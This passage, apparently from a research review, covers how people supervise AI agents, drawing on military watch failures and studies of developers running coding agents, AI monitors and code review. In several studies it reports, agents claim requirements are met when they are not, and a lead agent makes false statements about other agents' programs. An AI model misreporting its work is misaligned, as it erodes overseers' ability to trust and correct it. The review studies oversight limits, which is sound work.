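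U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) emphasises the lack of joint training, forceful backup and cohesion in the strike group. These causes have different remedies. Training with the carrier would have helped the sailors understand how its jets returned, but an automatic warning about the identification friend or foe (IFF) fault would have helped even a crew without that training.

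### Drone video in Jordan and Afghanistan

A watch team can miss a contact even when there is very little to watch. On 28 January 2024, a drone killed three American soldiers at Tower 22, a base in Jordan. Stars and Stripes (2025) recounts the attack based on the army's investigation. Just after 4 a.m., staff at the base learned that a channel linked to local militias had posted about plans for a drone attack. At 5:30 a.m., the team in the operations center were watching an American drone return from a surveillance flight. A minute later, their screen showed an unknown object approaching from the south, but they kept their attention and their camera on the American drone. People heard the attacking drone at 5:35.

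The team had about four minutes and only two aircraft to follow, so the problem looks more like a failure to divide attention than a shortage of time. It might have been enough for one person to follow the returning drone while another checked everything else.

On 21 February 2010, American helicopters fired on three vehicles in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan, and killed as many as 23 civilians. A Predator drone crew in Nevada had watched the vehicles on video for hours but misjudged who was in them. While watching, the crew was also exchanging messages with analysts in Florida and troops on the ground. In 2011 military officials told the *New York Times* that information overload was a major reason the crew had not paid enough attention to reports of children in the group.

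Major General Timothy McHale, who led the official investigation, put more weight on inaccurate and unprofessional reporting by the drone crew and on command posts that failed to analyse what they received. The transcript of the crew's conversation fits his account better, because the crew questioned reports of children and were keen to find weapons. Overload alone should make people miss both reassuring and threatening evidence, but this crew mostly discounted the reassuring evidence. Overload may still have made their bias worse, since checking an assumption takes time and attention.

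### Knowing how it ended

Investigators know which contact mattered, but the operator had to find it among all the others. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed that people who know an event's outcome judge it to have been more predictable than people who don't know it do. This is called hindsight bias, and people are usually unaware of it.

Knowing the outcome also affects how experts judge one another. In 1991 Robert Caplan and colleagues asked 112 anaesthesiologists to assess the care in a set of real cases. Each case had two versions, which described the same care but differed in whether the patient's injury was temporary or permanent. Changing a temporary injury to a permanent one reduced the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points.

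The finding that people around the Gettysburg had "sufficient information" may reflect this bias. The investigators could spend months combining information from several ships and aircraft, while the captain had to decide within minutes without all of it. A fairer test would be to show experienced crews only what was on the cruiser's displays and radio circuits, without telling them what happened, and see how many would fire. If most did, it would be hard to argue that the captain was unusually careless.

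### Busy watches that ended well

Investigators also rarely examine similar watches on which nothing went wrong. Suppose six out of ten accidents happened during a change of watch. If changes of watch take up only 5% of the working day, that is strong evidence that they are dangerous. But if the crews were just as tired every other day, finding that they were tired in all ten accidents would be little evidence that tiredness is dangerous.

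The headline of *Stress of Houthi Combat Was a Key Factor* (2025) calls combat stress a key factor in the series of accidents involving the carrier Truman. The Aviationist reports that investigators also mentioned the pace of operations in connection with a jet lost because a washer was missing from the carrier's arresting gear, the system of cables that stops landing jets. Combat may well have made all the accidents more likely, but the pressure lasted for much of the deployment, so it does not explain why any particular accident happened when it did.

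Faulty equipment raises the same difficulty. Air Force Times reports that the Houthis had tried to attack navy ships and aircraft more than 200 times since October 2023. TWZ reports that more than 30 American warships had taken part in the fighting and that the IFF problem was widespread. Shootdowns of friendly jets were extremely rare, so an IFF fault clearly did not make one inevitable, though it could have made one many times more likely.

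The navy could search its logs for every watch with returning jets and a recent attack, then record how often IFF was faulty, a new team was taking over or radar coverage was reduced. One shootdown would still be too few to estimate the risk reliably. Near misses would add cases if crews reported them consistently.

### Is lost awareness an explanation?

In 1995 the psychologist John Flach warned that situation awareness could become a circular explanation. An investigator might conclude that an operator made a mistake because the operator had lost situation awareness, then cite the mistake as evidence of that loss. Used this way, the term describes what happened but doesn't explain why.

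Another psychologist, Sidney Dekker, has argued that investigators who use the phrase compare what the operator knew with what everyone knows after the accident. By that standard, any overlooked fact that later proves important counts as lost awareness. The phrase can also imply that a better or more careful operator would have stayed aware, which can draw attention away from the displays and procedures.

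Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens defended the concept in 2008, partly on the grounds that researchers can measure it separately from performance, as Loft's group did in the submarine experiments. An explanation based on that measurement is not circular. The criticism applies more strongly to accidents, because nobody measured what the Gettysburg's captain knew during the watch.

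Investigators can still make the term "situational awareness" useful by stating which belief was wrong and finding evidence of it other than the final mistake. Reporting that "the captain had low situational awareness" suggests no particular remedy, whereas reporting that the team thought all the jets had landed suggests showing a list of aircraft still in the air. Similarly, reporting that the new watch did not know that IFF was faulty suggests changing the handover. Evidence from before the accident is especially valuable because hindsight cannot have affected it. For example, the captain's call to superiors that evening, made hours before anyone mistook a strike jet for a missile, showed that the captain had not expected the jets to take on air defence.

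## Experiments with people supervising AI agents

Unlike a radar operator, who mainly needs to know what each contact is doing, someone supervising AI agents also has to judge the work they produce, and wrong work can look just like correct work. Researchers have studied this mainly in programming, where many people now run several agents at once and they can test whether the finished code is right.

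### Three coding agents in three windows

Suppose a developer has three agents open in separate windows. One is adding a feature to a website, another is fixing a bug, and the third is writing tests. Each window fills with messages, commands and changes to the code. An agent may stop because it has a question, has hit an error or has finished. The developer then has to check that the new code does what they asked without breaking anything else, and that the three sets of changes work together.

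Supervisors can't easily predict when an agent will next need attention. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) collected about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers used Claude Code or Codex, the coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. On average, an agent took 4.3 minutes to complete a request and used tools about 11 times, for example to read a file or run a test. But half the requests needed two tool uses or fewer, while one in ten needed 30 or more.

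Agents also write between six and nine times as fast as the average adult reads. The median output speed was 46.8 tokens per second for Claude Code and 33.9 for Codex, where a token is about three-quarters of a word. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) converts the average adult reading speed of 238 words per minute to 5.3 tokens per second.

Over a whole request the gap is smaller, because the agent spends part of the time waiting for its tools. The totals reported by Zhu and colleagues average about 4,700 tokens, or 3,500 words, per request. Reading all of this output would take about 15 minutes, more than three times as long as the agent took to finish. With three agents working continuously, the developer would have to read for more than ten minutes for every minute they worked.

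Developers don't have to read all of this output. The token counts include reasoning that developers never see (about 41% of Codex's output), and they can skim much of the rest. But the number of agents a developer can handle depends on how much they skip. If each result takes two minutes to check and answer, the fan-out formula gives about three agents (4.3 / 2 + 1). A developer who spent 15 minutes on each result could not keep even two agents working.

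### Questions that wait for the same person

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) gives an example in which two agents have stopped work until the same person answers their questions. One is building a sales report, and its question is which time zone defines a business day. The other is building an online checkout, and its question is whether customers may combine a coupon with a loyalty discount.

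Each agent could instead search for the answer in old documents or code. Wang and colleagues model this choice. Let p be the probability that the records contain the answer, and a the probability that one search finds it if it is there. After k failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is

p × a × (1 − a)^k / (1 − p + p × (1 − a)^k).

Suppose there is a 60% chance that the answer is there (p) and a 50% chance that a search finds it if it is (a). The first search then has a 30% chance of success. If it fails, the second has a 21% chance, and if that fails too, the third has a 14% chance. Each failure makes it more likely that the answer isn't there, so eventually the agent should ask.

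An agent with other work to do may do better to ask its supervisor for help sooner, since it can keep working while it waits. However, this gives the supervisor more questions to answer. The best question to answer first depends on all the waiting tasks, so scoring each agent's priority separately cannot always give the best order. Wang and colleagues devised a method that estimates how much each pair of tasks would delay each other. In 864 synthetic cases, it reduced costs by an average of 18% to 31% compared with three common rules for when to ask.

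No people took part in these tests. In the model, the person always answers correctly and can answer one question per period, however long they have been away from the task. The model also leaves out the work of checking the agents' final output, so it describes only part of the developer's load.

### How developers cope now

In June 2026 Long and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft Research, interviewed 14 people in their organisation who often ran several coding sessions at once. Eight said they typically ran three. For most of them, the highest number they had ever run at once was between three and eight, although one person had handed small, separate jobs to 20 sessions in the cloud. The researchers had asked for people with extensive experience of running more than two sessions, so the participants were keen early users.

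The developers mostly started a second session to fill the time they would have spent waiting for the first. All 14 found that supervising the sessions took effort. Eleven divided the work so that agents would not interfere with one another. One developer had found that reconciling overlapping changes took longer than doing the tasks one after another would have.

Ten people arranged their screens so that they could see every session at a glance, but they still missed things, most often errors and requests for clarification that needed an immediate response. Some came back to a window to find that its agent had been waiting for an answer. Others forgot what they had asked an agent to do, and seven kept written logs partly for this reason. The drone operators at MIT had the same problems with noticing and remembering, although a forgotten coding agent usually just sits idle.

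### Testing a dashboard

Long and colleagues then built ParallelPilot, a tool that runs alongside a developer's usual coding agents. Before work starts, it shows which tasks depend on one another and which would change the same file, and suggests how to divide them among agents. It also keeps a summary of each session. During the work, a dashboard shows a card for each task. The card blinks if the agent has a question, hits an error or is inactive for a long time. When the agent reports that it is done, the card turns green and prompts the developer to check the result.

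In August 2026, 16 developers from the company tried ParallelPilot. Each had 20 minutes for each of two small software projects, one with the tool and one without. The researchers varied the order and which project went with the tool. Each project had six "tickets", or descriptions of something to build, including two that affected the same file and two that depended on each other. Developers could run several agents at once in both conditions.

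| Average result | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets completed, out of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Tickets completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Effort of tracking agents (1–7) | 4.63 | 2.75 |
| Noticing when agents finished or needed help (1–7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Feeling in control (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Success at redirecting agents (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.13 |

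Developers completed tickets 63% faster with the tool and ran about one more agent at their peak. They also found tracking easier and switching between sessions less disruptive. The small increases in control and in success at redirecting agents were not statistically significant, nor was the increase in trust in the output. With only 16 people, the experiment could have missed a modest improvement in any of these.

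The experiment cannot show which part of the tool helped. Developers who reported the largest improvements in planning and coordination also tended to have the largest gains in speed, while improvements in monitoring were associated with feeling more efficient but not reliably with working faster. Avoiding conflicts between agents may therefore have mattered more than the dashboard. The developers had also watched a short video about supervising agents before using ParallelPilot, and some of the gain may have come from its advice. Six of the eight who started with the tool said they applied what they had learned when they later worked without it, which would cause the experiment to underestimate the tool's benefit.

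The 63% figure also measures how many tickets developers completed, not how good their code was. The researchers confirmed that each completed ticket corresponded to a real change in the code, but developers did not have to review the code or merge it into a finished product. If they worked faster partly by checking less, they could lose the time they saved to fixing bugs later.

### An agent can finish and still be wrong

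ParallelPilot's dashboard can detect when an agent asks a question or returns an error message. But if an agent misunderstands a requirement and confidently reports that it has finished, its card turns green just as it would for correct work. The developer still has to check whether the code is right. The green dots on the Laval radar could mislead operators in a similar way.

A developer can notice that an agent is stuck just by looking at the card, but to redirect it they have to know what it was trying to do, what it has changed and why that was a mistake. When asked whether the output was easier to verify with or without ParallelPilot, nine of the 16 developers saw no difference, four said with it and three said without it.

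Better tracking may even have reduced developers' knowledge of their code. Some developers said that piecing together each agent's progress by hand had helped them remember it, and that they thought less hard when the dashboard did it for them. One felt less inclined to inspect the work in depth, because seeing the plan on the screen made them want to keep going. Loft's group found a similar drawback of automation in the submarine simulations. The evidence from ParallelPilot is weaker, since it comes from interviews and nobody tested what the developers knew.

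### Missing errors with only one agent

People miss many errors even when they supervise only one agent. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people who knew some Python used a coding agent to write six short functions, one at a time. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had an obvious fault that failed an automatic check in two others, and had a silent defect that passed the check in the remaining two. The instructions warned participants that the check covered only basic functions.

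One task was to add up a customer's charges. The agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal the error, but a test with a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

Participants fixed the silent defect in 10 of 36 tasks in the first round. After seeing how their first three solutions had done, they fixed it in 18 of 35 tasks in the second round. The table shows how far they got in all 71 tasks.

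| What participants did | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Made at least one check of their own | 65 |
| Checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence of the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

People fixed two more defects without a targeted check. The most common failure, in 23 tasks, was making only general checks, such as rerunning an example or asking the agent to look over its own code. In five other tasks, people's tests exposed the defect, but they did not realise what the output meant.

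Participants made about as many checks of their own in the second round as in the first, so the improvement seems to have come from better checks. Seeing their mistakes may have taught them what to look for, but no group did both rounds without seeing results, so practice could also explain the improvement.

People's confidence was a poor guide to whether they had missed a silent defect. In 79% of the tasks where they left one in place, they rated their confidence that the solution met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time spent was a better guide, averaging 10.8 minutes on tasks where people fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes where they did not, although fixing it must have taken some of the extra time. A developer with other agents waiting would be under pressure to spend less time on each task.

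These detection rates depend heavily on the defect. Participants fixed the defect in 75% of attempts at the billing task but in only 8% of attempts at another. Beginners fixed about 17% of silent defects and advanced programmers 57%. Detection may also have been higher than in ordinary work because a third of the tasks contained a silent defect. If an agent made such mistakes only once in a hundred tasks, people would have less reason to look for them.

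An obvious failure may make people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. When a silent defect came straight after a task with an obvious fault, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When a correct task came in between, they fixed it in only 1 of 11. Those 11 cases came from six people, so the difference needs confirmation. If it is real, people may relax too soon, because one agent's errors can come in clusters. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) analysed errors in 163 recorded sessions with coding agents. Models that included an agent's earlier errors predicted later ones better than models that did not. The analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that supervisors should look more closely at an agent that has just made a mistake.

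### Reading the agent's account of its work

Another approach is to look at how an agent reached its answer. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested this in three studies of an agent that uses a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. The agent showed its plan, a description of each action and screenshots of the pages it visited.

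In the first study, participants had the agent do three tasks at once: order a pizza, list tuna recipes from a website, and work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Of the attempts that reached an answer, 1 of 9 pizza orders, 5 of 10 recipe lists and 10 of 12 aquarium calculations were wrong. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Only three people noticed the estimate, and none of them reached the right answer. Two people, one of whom happened to be watching at the right moment, noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington state, which affected the price.

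Many participants found the account of the agent's actions too long and repetitive. This study does not show that running three tasks at once caused the errors, because nobody ran the same tasks one at a time.

The researchers next tested three kinds of summary, with participants judging one finished answer at a time. People rejected 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to evidence, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between summaries, so the ranking is uncertain. People who accepted wrong answers often explained that the agent's process seemed reasonable, but an agent can follow a reasonable process and still make an error such as misreading a price.

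For the third study, the researchers made a display that combined the list of requirements with links to the relevant screenshots. They compared it with the original display, using a new group of 12 people. When people correctly rejected a wrong answer, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the old one. But judging by the accuracy figures, they accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers with each display. The new display also made them more confident in the wrong answers they accepted, with an average rating of 4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6 for the old one.

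The ticks on the list may be partly responsible. A tick appeared if the agent reported meeting a requirement, even if it had not. The list therefore made it easier to check what the agent reported but provided no independent evidence that the report was true. With so few participants, the size of the effect on confidence is very uncertain.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people need to supervise agents while they run, because reviewing finished output cannot reliably catch their errors. This can help, as it did when someone caught the aquarium assumption by watching at the right moment. But such supervision gets harder as the number of agents grows, because a developer watching one window cannot watch the others.

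### Does adding agents lead to more missed errors?

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes "oversight saturation", in which agents produce more than people can review and people begin to approve it reflexively. The idea fits the earlier findings on alarms and automation, but it comes from a framework for classifying risks, not an experiment. Searches found no experiment that varied the number of AI agents and counted the errors people missed. ParallelPilot's developers chose how many agents to run, and the participants in *Looks Fine to Me* had only one.

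More agents usually means more switching between tasks, but it also means more results to check, so such an experiment would need to separate these two effects. Researchers could ask 50 developers to each do three one-hour sessions on different days, in varying order, and to accept or reject every result.

| Agents | Results to check | Results with a silent defect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 3 |
| 4 | 12 | 3 |
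| 4 | 48 | 12 |

If developers missed a larger share of defects when the same 12 results came from four agents, switching and divided attention would be the likely cause. If they missed a larger share when four agents produced 48 results, the likely cause would be having less time to check each one. A dashboard might help with switching and divided attention but could do little about the lack of time.

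With 50 developers, each of the smaller sessions would include 150 defects. That would give the researchers roughly an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 40% to 25% in the share of defects that developers find. They would have to rotate the defects among the sessions, because some are much harder to find than others. They could also record how long developers took to answer agents' questions, and ask developers during the work what each agent was doing. A version with very few defects would be closer to real work, but it would need many more hours to include enough of them.

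### Can another AI do the watching?

People often suggest having another AI system watch the agents, since it can read everything they write and doesn't get bored. ParallelPilot did this to some extent, using an AI model to read the agents' logs and decide when a card should blink. But noticing a question or an error message is much easier than judging the code, and an AI monitor following many agents might lose track as people do.

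*Switch-SWE* (Chang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested whether coding agents lose track when they move between unfinished tasks. Seven agents each did 200 programming tasks from 19 software projects in two ways. In one, the agent received all the requests for a task one after another. In the other, it also had to work on four other tasks from the same project between those requests. Each task had its own copy of the files, so the agent's partial work was always there when it returned.

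All seven agents did worse when they had to switch. On average, they solved 45.7% of the tasks without switching and 34.2% with it, a drop of 11.5 percentage points. The drop ranged from 6 to 15 points. Some agents confused the requirements of different tasks, and others lost track of what they had already done. People often make these mistakes too, but an agent has a written record of the conversation to draw on.

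Chang and colleagues reduced the problem fairly easily by adding software that picked out the parts of the conversation relevant to the current task and kept a short summary of the task's progress. With switching, one of the two models they tested went from solving 31.5% of the tasks to 47%, and the other from 43% to 48.5%. Both then did about as well as they did without switching.

These agents were doing the tasks themselves, so the results do not show how well an AI system would monitor others. A company could avoid most of the switching by giving each agent its own monitor, but a monitor that followed only one agent would miss conflicts between agents.

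A harder problem is that an AI monitor may make the same mistakes as the agent it watches. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that AI monitors face the same risks as the agents, and that spotting a problem does not by itself prevent it. Some participants in *Looks Fine to Me* asked the agent to check its own code or write tests for it. If the agent had misunderstood how refunds work, its tests could easily contain the same misunderstanding.

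How much an automated monitor helps depends on how many errors it catches. Suppose 10 of every 100 results are wrong, and the monitor flags 8 of those 10 along with 5 correct results. The developer then reviews 13 results instead of 100 and, if they handle all 13 correctly, two errors get through. A developer who reviewed all 100 without a monitor and caught 39% of the errors, the overall rate in *Looks Fine to Me*, would miss about six. But if the monitor shared the agent's blind spots and flagged only three of the errors, seven would get through, and the developer would have little reason to look for them.

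Agents with nearly the same accuracy can need different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, one needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%.

People and AI systems may also catch different errors. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes three experiments in which a scientist worked with a lead AI agent and several other agents. In two of them, the scientist caught 18% of the errors that the team corrected, not counting the scientist's own. Counted the same way, the lead agent caught 18% and 22%. In the third, the scientist caught 8% and the lead agent 25%. The agents often diagnosed problems from code and logs, while the scientist checked whether results made physical sense. A team might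 therefore do best to have an AI monitor check the logs and use the person's time for questions that require knowledge of the subject. The records cover only errors that somebody caught, so the number that everyone missed is unknown.

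## Surveys, interviews and work records on AI agents

Most of the experiments with AI agents lasted an hour or two. To learn what happens over months of ordinary work, researchers have surveyed workers, interviewed developers and analysed companies' records. None of these studies counted the errors that people missed, so they can show signs of overload but not how much harm it did.

### "AI brain fry"

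In March 2026, researchers from the Boston Consulting Group (BCG) and the University of California, Riverside, published an article in the *Harvard Business Review* about what they called "AI brain fry". They surveyed 1,488 US workers at large companies, according to BCG's *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”* (2026), and asked whether they had ever experienced mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools beyond their cognitive capacity. Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026) reports that 14% of those who used AI said yes. Some described headaches, a "buzzing" feeling or a mental fog. After a long session reworking ideas with AI, a finance director could no longer tell whether the result made sense and had to leave it until the next day.

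People whose work with AI required a lot of oversight reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload, according to *‘AI brain fry’ is real* (Rogelberg, 2026). People who used up to three AI tools said the tools made them more productive, but those who used four or more reported much lower productivity. Among workers with brain fry, 34% intended to leave their company, compared with 25% of other workers. Those with brain fry also reported making more minor and serious mistakes, according to Help Net Security's *More AI tools, more burnout! New research explains why*, which gives no figures for this.

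The 14% is hard to interpret because the question asked people to judge both whether they had been mentally exhausted and whether too much AI was the reason. Someone worn out by a deadline might blame the chatbot they were using at the time. The question also asked whether this had ever happened, so the 14% includes people who had one bad afternoon as well as people who are exhausted every day. It is the share of AI users who remember at least one such episode, not the share who are overloaded at any given time.

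Fatigue's links with oversight and errors are also uncertain, because the researchers surveyed people only once and relied on what they reported about themselves. Demanding jobs may involve both more AI to oversee and more fatigue from other causes. People who feel foggy may also remember more of their mistakes. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) lists an increased workload as another predictor of fatigue, so some people may have been tired simply because they had more to do. People who used AI to take over routine tasks reported less burnout.

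The survey also provides little evidence about how many agents one person can supervise. A developer running ten sessions of the same coding agent is using one tool, while an office worker who switches between four chatbots may not be supervising any agents. Rogelberg gives reading and interpreting text from a language model as an example of work that needs a lot of oversight, and contrasts it with using an agent that completes administrative tasks. The drop in productivity after three tools is therefore not evidence that one person can supervise at most three agents.

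BCG advises companies on adopting AI, so it had a commercial reason to present brain fry as a serious problem that better management can solve, and the article ends with advice to managers. That doesn't make the respondents' answers false, but a study would be more convincing if it followed the same people as they went from one agent to five and asked them several times a day how tired they were.

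### The shortcuts developers take

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 about how they kept coding agents under control. Developers did much of this work before the agent started. They listed things it must never delete, worked out a plan with it and divided large jobs into small ones. They rarely watched an agent while it ran, perhaps because small jobs finished quickly and they could check the result afterwards.

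Checking the agent's code was often slow because the developers had not written it themselves. One developer spent a long time trying to understand the code just to change a font size. If the agent had to fix something, developers felt they had to review everything again, since the fix might have changed other parts. A result that takes ten minutes to review therefore takes half an hour if the agent needs three attempts. Each failed attempt lengthens the interaction time in the fan-out formula.

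To save time, developers relied on four shortcuts.

| What developers relied on | How it can mislead them |
|---|---|
| The agent's plan | The agent may not follow it |
| Passing tests | The tests may not cover the requirement that the agent misunderstood |
| A quick look at the code or the agent's summary | Wrong code can look like correct code |
| The agent's judgement on unfamiliar subjects | These are the subjects on which the developer is least able to spot a mistake |

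One developer had released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. Another gave the same request to two agents and trusted the answer more if they agreed. This is a good check if the agents make unrelated mistakes, because two agents that are each wrong 10% of the time will both be wrong only 1% of the time. But if the request is ambiguous and both misread it in the same way, they could agree on a wrong answer almost 10% of the time.

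Some developers checked code more carefully when more was at stake. One read and approved every line that other people would depend on, while another let agents "run wild" on prototypes. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. That seems fair, since nobody could read everything that agents write. But the interviews cannot show how many errors developers missed by taking shortcuts, or whether they took more shortcuts when they had more agents. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and the developers gave their agents fairly small tasks. Agents now often do work that would take a person a day, which makes a final review harder.

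### From two agents to a dozen

Developers who write about their own limits give very different numbers. In *Your parallel Agent limit*, Osmani (April 2026) put the limit at three or four sessions, depending on the work. Osmani found two agents working on new design problems more tiring than four making well-defined routine changes. Part of the strain came from worrying about what an unwatched agent might be getting wrong.

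In *How Agents Work With Parallel Agents*, Duthu (2026) describes having advised in March against running more than two agents, because each needed constant help. By June, Duthu sometimes had a dozen sessions open and felt less harassed. The agents could now carry a task through from a clear goal, and a new screen showed which of them needed attention. Duthu kept some of the dozen sessions open after they had finished, in case a reviewer asked for changes, so fewer than a dozen agents were working.

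Duthu says that more than two agents almost never needed help within the same five minutes. This is plausible if agents seldom ask for help. Suppose 12 agents each need help at random moments, on average once every two hours. More than two will ask in only about 1% of five-minute periods. If each asks every 20 minutes on average, this rises to 58%. Longer neglect times can therefore let one person comfortably handle a number of agents that would otherwise be too many.

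Some of the work moved to Duthu's colleagues, who had to review more code. In three weeks, Duthu's agents handled about 30 small tasks, some of which may not have been worth a reviewer's time. Other AI agents now check the code before a person sees it, but Duthu cannot yet show that they catch what a careful person would. Both accounts are only illustrations, because Duthu works for a company that sells tools for merging code and people who write about running many agents are probably not typical developers.

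### What happened to review when output doubled

Work records show the same shift from writing to reviewing on a much larger scale. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines 196,212 pull requests, or proposed code changes, from 802 developers at a software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to double their output with AI within a year, measured by the number of pull requests each developer completed per month.

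The average number of changes per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The median change also grew, from 35 lines to 61, so the increase did not come from splitting work into smaller pieces. Total changes rose to 3.1 times their earlier level, partly because there were more developers, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level.

The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment also fell, from about 39% to 21%. The table converts these percentages into numbers of changes, starting from 100 in early 2025.

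| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All changes | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed and commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved without comment | 50 | about 145 |
| No person reviewed | 11 | about 100 |

The number of changes with a written review rose only slightly faster than the number of reviewers. The typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. This pattern would result if reviewers had a fixed amount of time for careful reading and dealt with the remaining changes quickly.

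But the records do not show that reviewers were overloaded. Nobody measured how tired they were or how long they spent reading. A reviewer can read a change carefully and have nothing to add, especially if an AI reviewer has already pointed out the obvious problems. The company also chose to let some changes through without human review, which may have been a sensible way to prevent overload. The decline was not limited to AI-written code. When He and colleagues compared changes by the same developer in the same month, people were equally likely to review those labelled as AI-written and those that were not. The labelled changes took about 20% longer to go from first human review to completion.

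The share of changes that developers later reversed did not increase, which is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But because output grew so much, the number of reversals per developer still rose by about 40%. Reversals also exclude any faults that nobody noticed, that developers repaired instead, or that appeared after the study ended. To find out whether reviewers were missing more faults, researchers would need to know how many defects the approved code contained.

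The company had unlimited budgets for AI tools, so its experience may be unusual. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked at public code from 224 organisations and found a smaller difference. People reviewed about 80% of changes that showed no sign of AI, and the rate for AI-written changes was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. Weighting the analysis by contributor removed the gap, which suggests that a few very productive people caused it. The review rate fell below 30% for a group the paper calls "fleet operators". But people had reviewed only about half of that group's changes in early 2024, before coding agents were in use, so agents explain only part of the difference.

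Interviews in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) suggest that developers turn to AI reviewers because they have more changes to review. In the paper's survey, 79% of respondents used AI to help them understand changes, but only 13% used it to decide which changes to look at first. Developers with more changes than they can read may benefit more from help choosing changes than from help understanding them.

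### Agents that share an environment

Someone supervising ten agents has ten results to check and, if the agents are editing the same program, also has to check that the results work together. For example, one agent might change the program to store prices in cents instead of dollars, while another writes an invoice page that treats them as dollars. Each change may pass its own tests, but customers will be billed a hundred times the right amount.

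As with drones, the number of pairs that could conflict grows quickly. For n agents, it is

n × (n − 1) / 2,

which is 3 for three agents and 45 for ten. Suppose each agent has a 10% chance of making an error of its own, and each pair has a 2% chance of a conflict. Three agents will produce 0.3 errors and 0.06 conflicts on average. Ten will produce 1 error and 0.9 conflicts, and 20 will produce 2 errors and 3.8 conflicts. A supervisor who moves from three agents to 20 therefore has a different job, because most of the problems now lie between agents and a review of each agent's work on its own may not reveal them.

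In practice, most pairs of agents may never interact. In Bernstein's *Ten worktrees, ten agents, one merge train* (2026), the developer of a tool for running coding agents describes having ten of them write ten features at once. Each agent worked on its own copy of the code, and combining the copies produced only three conflicts. However, software for combining code detects overlapping edits but not incompatible assumptions like the one about prices. Supervisors can reduce both kinds of conflict by dividing the work carefully, which ParallelPilot helped developers do.

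Supervisors have less control when some of the agents belong to other organisations. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* points out that a company can set rules for all the agents in its own system, but not for those its agents meet in a shared marketplace or on the open internet. A supervisor there might see two agents in conflict but be able to stop only one.

### Who made and caught the errors in an X-ray laboratory

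*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* describes experiments that show how errors spread within a team sharing one instrument. A scientist used AI agents to map samples of tiny crystals with X-rays, in three sessions totalling more than 50 active hours. A lead agent passed the scientist's instructions to specialist agents, which operated the instrument, analysed the data, chose where to measure next and reported the results. The agents could analyse data and write reports at the same time, but with a single instrument and sample they mostly had to take measurements one after another, which limited the ways they could interfere with one another.

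The lead agent introduced between 45% and 61% of the errors that the team later corrected, but it also sent about 70% of the messages, so this does not mean it was less reliable than the others. The specialist agents introduced most of the rest. The scientist's errors were mostly slips, such as giving the wrong data folder or a value ten times too large or too small, and agents caught several of them.

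Between 59% and 68% of corrections involved more than one participant in making, catching or fixing the error. In the second session, the specialist agents caught far more of the others' errors than the scientist did, and many of these were false statements by the lead agent about the specialists' own programs. The lead agent had less working memory in that session, and the software condensed its record of the conversation 21 times, compared with once or twice in the other sessions. A lead agent spares the supervisor from following every specialist, but it can misreport what they are doing.

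One error shows why it helps to check results as well as agents' reports. The scientist wanted measurements as little as 0.01 mm apart, and the lead agent confirmed that the system had this setting. But the scientist noticed on the map of results that the measurements were still on a 0.05 mm grid. The setting was correct but had no effect, so a specialist agent fixed the code.

The study involved only one scientist. AI models did most of the error tracing, although people and other models checked samples. The researchers did not measure the scientist's workload or try teams of different sizes, so the records cannot show how many agents it takes to overload the person.

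### Does oversight wear down the overseer?

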